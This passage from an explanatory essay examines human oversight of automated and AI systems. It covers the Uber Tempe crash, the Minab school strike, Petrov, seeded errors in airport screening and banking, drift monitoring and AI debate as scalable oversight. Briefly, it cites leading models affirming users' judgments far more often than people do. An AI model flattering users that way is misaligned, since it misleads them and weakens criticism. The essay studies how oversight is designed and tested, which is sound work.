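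The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, although putting on a television show is a more deliberate choice than drifting off on an empty road. Uber had reason to expect such distraction. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and in less than a year Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely checked the in-car video.

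Uber had also removed several protections against an inattentive operator. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the Volvo braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it did not warn the operator during that second.

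About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that it was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came a fifth of a second before impact. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, still too late for a three-second response, but its automatic brakes didn't need her to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board's chairman put more emphasis on the company's role. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), he called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that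 hadn't made safety its top priority. Uber later went back to two operators per car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### The school in Minab

Most of what the public knows about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, comes from unnamed officials quoted in the press, whereas the Tempe investigators had video, phone records and data for each fraction of a second. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, cites Bloomberg's count of at least 123 children killed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

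Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation so far. According to news reports described by Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry blamed old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards compound, and US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. But satellite images showed that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the US coverage.

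The overseers were the military staff who reviewed and approved targets. The public doesn't know who they were, what they saw on their screens or how long they spent on this target. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, they used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and proposes ways to carry out a strike. Maven can cut planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

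The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Unlike Cigna's 1.2 seconds, this figure isn't a review time, because many teams could have worked at once and may have vetted some of the targets long before the war.

The evidence that reliance on AI contributed is weaker. US officials cited by 凤凰网 said that some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, depended too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, each side left it to the other to catch such flaws, the same gap that Gaube and colleagues' template exposed in hiring.

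In that case, the missing condition was knowledge. Semafor points out that a reviewer with the same outdated record as the machine would have had little reason to object, however carefully she looked. People working without AI could have made the same mistake from that record, although they might have worked slowly enough for someone to find the analyst's note. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one.

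Maven included Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently didn't play a decisive role in choosing the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A human may well have made the final decision about the school, but that doesn't establish whether the person could have known it was a school.

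The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It still hadn't released the results by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). An official account could considerably change our understanding of the strike, especially of what the reviewers saw.

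### Who takes the blame

In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over Herzberg's death. A year later, the operator was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

This outcome resembles M.C. Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which an operator who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

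Tempe fits the second part better than the first. The operator was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber had disabled the automatic braking that might have saved Herzberg. But she had several seconds in which she could have prevented the crash, and she wasn't watching the road because she had chosen to do something else. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that. It is harder to defend punishing her lapse but none of the decisions that made it so dangerous.

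The Cigna doctors knew little about the cases they signed. Their signatures were useful to Cigna because state rules required a doctor's review, and the signatures made it look as though one had taken place. Clyde complains that human reviewers have to accept responsibility for decisions without having any real power. That fairly describes these doctors' position, although most of the criticism and the lawsuit were directed at the company.

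In the Netherlands, the blame fell first on the parents, whom the state called fraudsters, and eventually on the cabinet. The caseworkers who applied the label were not the main people blamed. Elish's term doesn't fit the parents, because they weren't overseers, but they had the least control over the system.

Minab could still become a clear example of Elish's idea. According to Futurism, officials told The New York Times that bombing the school was ultimately "human error" regardless of how the target was selected. Almost any failure is human error if the term covers whoever left the database out of date, whoever kept the analyst's note in a separate system and whoever approved the strike. Both parts of Elish's idea would apply if an inquiry blamed only the person who approved the strike, who may have seen nothing wrong on the screen.

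An organisation can also involve people in a system without giving them any power over it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group that couldn't change how it used the algorithm. Blaming those advisers would have been much less fair than blaming the operator in Tempe.

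### Stanislav Petrov and the catches nobody records

The best-known case of a person who was right to distrust a machine is from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that received warnings from satellites watching American missile bases. The system reported one launch and then four more, and it rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, but he had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

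Petrov met all four conditions reasonably well, and he had information from outside the satellite system. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and had doubts about it, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The reviewers of the target in Minab may have had no independent source.

The odds were also in his favor, because a nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given night that nearly all alarms will be false unless the system is extraordinarily reliable. The same problem arises when a lie detector is used on mostly honest people.

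The Petrov case is weak evidence that a human must stay in the loop, though people often cite it as proof, because it is a single incident. He later said that he had been only about 50% sure that the warning was false. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and someone higher up might then have dismissed it. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have looked like a disastrous failure to follow procedure. Although he was right, his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log properly. Petrov believed that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the system.

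The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, and ordinary successes leave much less of a record. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before Herzberg died. The NTSB reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents across the whole test fleet, and in most of them another vehicle hit the test car. That count leaves out the crashes that operators prevented by braking. Without that number, we can't tell whether the operators were usually good at catching the software's mistakes or whether the software had rarely made a dangerous one.

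## Organisational safeguards and how far they have been tested

An organisation can measure how well its overseers catch errors without waiting for a disaster, by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many the overseers correct. These are called seeded errors, and airports have used them for at least two decades.

### False weapons in real luggage

Bombs and guns almost never turn up in hand luggage, and people often miss things they rarely see. In laboratory searches, making the target rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns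 whether it was a projected image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the image removed. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of these images.

There is good laboratory evidence that planted targets help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was much more common and showed the answer after each one. In a later experiment with two different targets, students improved mainly at finding the one the researchers planted more often. Planting guns may therefore do little to help a screener find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

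False alarms stayed very rare in the first experiment, but this may not hold for harder tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with threat image projection than at airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

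The false weapons also measure screeners' performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. If one set of images gives reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large gives

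kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. By the formula, 200 images would give about 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. As average scores rose, the differences between screeners shrank, and by the last six months a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images. More than 80% of the screeners saw fewer than that. An airport therefore has to keep replacing the easy images to tell its weaker screeners from its stronger ones.

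Screeners with higher scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners caught only 79% of those items, a smaller share than they caught of the false ones. Some false images are probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of the images had either a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these faults instead of for weapons.

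### Seeded errors in an office

The bank from earlier sections could plant four wrong refusals a day among the loan officer's 200 files. After two working weeks she has seen 40 planted errors and caught 12, a catch rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, which rules out an excellent overseer, but she could be poor or mediocre. Narrowing the margin to ±5 percentage points would take roughly 320 planted errors, or 16 weeks at the same pace.

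Her override rate alone gives no such estimate. If she changes 5% of all refusals, she may be catching every wrong one or none of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. The bank should also plant refusals it knows are right, to measure how often she overturns correct ones. It has to remove the planted cases before any letters go out.

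It matters whether the bank counts an error as caught when a reviewer notices it or only when the reviewer corrects it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right, so noticing an error often did not change the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, usefully distinguishes how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the planted defect.

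Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI that turns questions into database queries. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90% of the errors planted to test them, but the system's overall score stopped only 43.7% of the AI's own wrong answers. The test involved no human overseers, but a bank that tests its loan officer with obvious planted mistakes could similarly overestimate how well the officer catches real ones.

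Seeding can make decisions worse by leading people to expect too many errors. Suppose that 5% of the real refusals are wrong, and that seeding raises the officer's catch rate from 30% to 40% but also raises her false override rate by one percentage point. She then corrects one more wrong refusal a day but overturns about two more correct ones. The bank might still want the measurement, but it could seed errors for a few weeks at a time instead of permanently.

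### Monitoring the totals

A single reviewer may not notice drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour, even if it is obvious in the totals. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply to the bank each month and the model usually refuses 200 of them. After a software update, it refuses 260. Chance alone would usually move the figure by about 13 either way, so an increase of 60 is a clear warning. But if four officers share the work, each sees less than one extra refusal a day.

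To monitor for this, the bank or the developer records the normal range for figures such as refusals by type of applicant, missing data and average scores, then investigates anything outside that range. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers track such shifts, because a doctor treating patients under time pressure is less able to see them. Their experiment didn't test such monitoring. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a journal editorial's similar recommendation that breast imaging clinics regularly check an AI's accuracy on their own cases, especially after updates.

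A fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool replaced some family histories with zeros. Call workers could see only that an individual score looked odd, but someone monitoring the number of zeros each week would probably have noticed the fault much sooner than the county did.

A change in the totals isn't necessarily an error. More self-employed people may be unable to repay during a recession, so refusals should rise. A broken model could also refuse the usual 200 people but choose the wrong ones, so the total would look normal. A model that was unfair from the start would stay within its normal range too. The bank therefore has to check a sample of cases for accuracy, including some where the officer agreed with the model, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes. It also has to limit the number of alarms. If it tracks 100 figures and investigates every result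 that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it can expect about five false alarms each round.

### A second reviewer

The effect of having a second person review the same case depends on how the bank combines the two opinions. Suppose two loan officers each catch 30% of wrong refusals and wrongly overturn 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for overturning a refusal | Catch rate | False override rate |
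|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two officers objects | 51% | 9.75% |
| Both officers object | 9% | 0.25% |

If 5% of the model's refusals are wrong, letting either of two officers overturn a refusal makes decisions less accurate than using one officer. Requiring both to object makes decisions slightly more accurate than the model alone, but leaves most wrongly refused applicants without a loan. A bank that cares most about those applicants might still let either officer overturn a refusal.

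In practice the mistakes will overlap, particularly if the second officer can see what the first decided. Laboratory evidence on rare targets is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced misses and another in which it didn't, and they warn that the cost may be prohibitive.

A cheaper option is to review only the cases most likely to contain errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must start paying part of the cost of benefits, which could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states. One way to avoid this expense is to have an experienced reviewer check a caseworker's decision before the state pays the benefits.

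The simulation compared three ways to direct the reviewers. A statistical model could rank cases by risk, leaving the reviewers to search for errors. A language model could read the case files and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Or the agency could combine the two, with reviewers checking the flags first, in order of risk, and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases.

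The payment errors came from real government audits, but the performance of the AI and the reviewers is assumed:

| Assumption | Searching one part of a case | Checking one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it at these rates, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took reviewers about seven times as long.

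Part of that advantage follows from the assumptions. A flag leads to a correction 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so each correction takes about eight minutes of review. A search would take 20 minutes per correction even if every part searched contained an error. The simulation's 20-minute search time may also be too long, since reviewers in one state reportedly checked two kinds of income in under five minutes. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, including the review times, and the combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions where both methods worked. That makes the result more credible, but only a trial can show how many errors the AI would find and whether reviewers would handle its flags properly.

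The estimates leave out the cost of building the system, the time spent correcting errors, and the burden on families if reviews slow down approvals or lead to more requests for documents. The AI also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the combined method, a reviewer who checks a flag doesn't search the rest of that case, so a flag on one mistake could lead the reviewer to miss a larger one.

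### Limits on time and workload

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or do another task. The limit probably comes from research on simpler vigilance tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested longer sessions at an airport over four months. It randomly assigned screeners to keep the 20-minute limit or to work for up to an hour, and analysed the 41 who completed enough sessions.

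For screeners allowed to work longer, the share of fake weapons caught didn't fall over time when the workload was low or average. When bags came quickly, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more. In an earlier study the researchers cite, screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% at first but only 87% after half an hour. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The screeners allowed to work longer could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so their results don't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

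In breast screening, a large randomised trial found no decline in cancer detection during the day. Health Imaging reports that radiologists found cancer in 0.83–0.88% of the women whose scans they read first and 0.85% of those they read later. The researchers didn't control reading conditions, and radiologists may have taken breaks when they needed them.

These results suggest that limiting the pace could matter more than limiting the length of a session. A bank could give its loan officer a break every 20 minutes and still expect 200 decisions a day, which would leave her even less time for each file. Halving her caseload would slow the pace, but the bank would need a second officer. To test whether the expense was worthwhile, the bank could randomly assign officers to different caseloads and compare the share of seeded errors they catch.

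### Practice without the machine

Regular work without the machine might stop overseers from losing the skills they need to correct it. The decline in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors is a reason to consider this, though it is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors assess a case before seeing the AI's answer may help preserve their skills, though it takes extra time. Their experiment was too short to test whether it preserves skills.

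Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them if the AI improves care. In the two colonoscopy trials described earlier, AI helped doctors find adenomas in about 9 to 14 more patients per 100. A hospital that switched it off for practice might therefore miss adenomas in that many patients. Doctors could avoid most of this harm by deciding first and then consulting the AI, or by practising on old cases with known outcomes. Old cases also let them learn from their mistakes, but may not prepare them to examine a patient during a system failure.

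### AI critics and debates

Another proposal is to give the overseer an AI assistant to help her check the machine. In critique, a model lists possible faults in an output. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a person can judge an argument about a problem she couldn't solve herself. They call this kind of help "scalable oversight" because it is meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

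Human judges can learn from debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, though this rise was far from statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The human judge may therefore be the weaker part of the procedure.

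An improvement on a person's earlier beliefs doesn't show that debate was necessary, because she might have learned as much by questioning one model. *Confirmation bias* tested its assisted procedures against just consulting the model in two studies with human judges, and found no overall advantage for the assisted procedures. Its researchers knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such procedure had beaten open consultation. Earlier studies had favoured debate, but their consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultation look worse than it would with a model that usually tries to give the right answer.

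Debate may also become less effective as the debaters become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

The assistant may also miss the same errors as the system it checks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using different checkers caught 22 errors that the best system missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study didn't count false positives, and combining the systems' lists would presumably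 combine those too.

Training that rewards human approval could make this problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human reviewers tend to miss the errors that remain in AI-generated research after such training. An AI checker trained the same way could miss those errors too. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason to test AI checkers on naturally occurring mistakes as well as planted ones.

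Showing human reviewers the same AI critique can also make their judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was accurate, or that all four people accepted its choice of issues. When the researchers asked the AI to assess its own critique, it gave the critique an 8 and found no faults. An organisation that wants independent opinions should probably collect them before showing anyone the critique.

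### Evidence and approval before adoption

All these safeguards assume that the organisation should be using the machine. Green has proposed a process called institutional oversight, in which a government agency would first have to justify an algorithm and its human oversight, with evidence in a written report, before adopting the algorithm.

The algorithm's role would depend on its reliability and on how much individual judgment the decision needs. An unreliable algorithm should have no role in a decision that needs a lot of judgment. A reliable one could mostly decide cases that follow clear rules. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. Green wants researchers to test how people make decisions with the algorithm, first with members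 of the public and then with the professionals who will use it, and to keep monitoring this after adoption.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before using surveillance technology, and must publish reports on its proposed use. Green suggests US state and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

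Green's procedure would make it harder for managers to blame an overseer for a bad system. After facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented that arrest, but the procedure would have made the department defend the system before using it.

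The obvious objections are cost and delay. A small agency may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments, and it would have to repeat at least some of them when the algorithm changed. Delay can also harm people if the algorithm is better than current practice. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a tool would reduce its error rate from 8% to 7%. A year spent on review means 1,000 more wrong decisions. But if the tool would have raised the error rate to 9%, the review prevents 1,000 errors for each year the agency would have used it.

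Green accepts that the procedure adds to agencies' burden and proposes it only for decisions above some threshold of importance. A small, closely monitored pilot could reduce the delay and would provide more realistic evidence than a laboratory, but it would expose some people to the tool before anyone knew whether it was safe. Public approval doesn't guarantee good oversight either, since Waldman and Martin's findings on legitimacy suggest that a council might approve a reviewer who is reassuring but ineffective. Requiring the agency to publish the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches would make that less likely.

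### The people around the overseer

Banks argues that good oversight depends on working relationships and that AI may weaken them. Professionals may stop asking colleagues for advice because AI outputs look so certain. Agreeable chatbots may also get people used to agreement, making them less willing to hear criticism from a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

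On this view, the organisation should protect time for staff to discuss difficult cases, even when they disagree, and put them in regular contact with the system's developers. But such contact could also spread mistakes. Colleagues who share a prejudice may reinforce it, as the Dutch benefits staff who investigated every Ghanaian applicant may have done. A bank could test the idea by randomly assigning some teams to a weekly case discussion and giving every team the same seeded errors. A one-hour meeting of eight people would take as much staff time as one officer now spends on 200 refusals.
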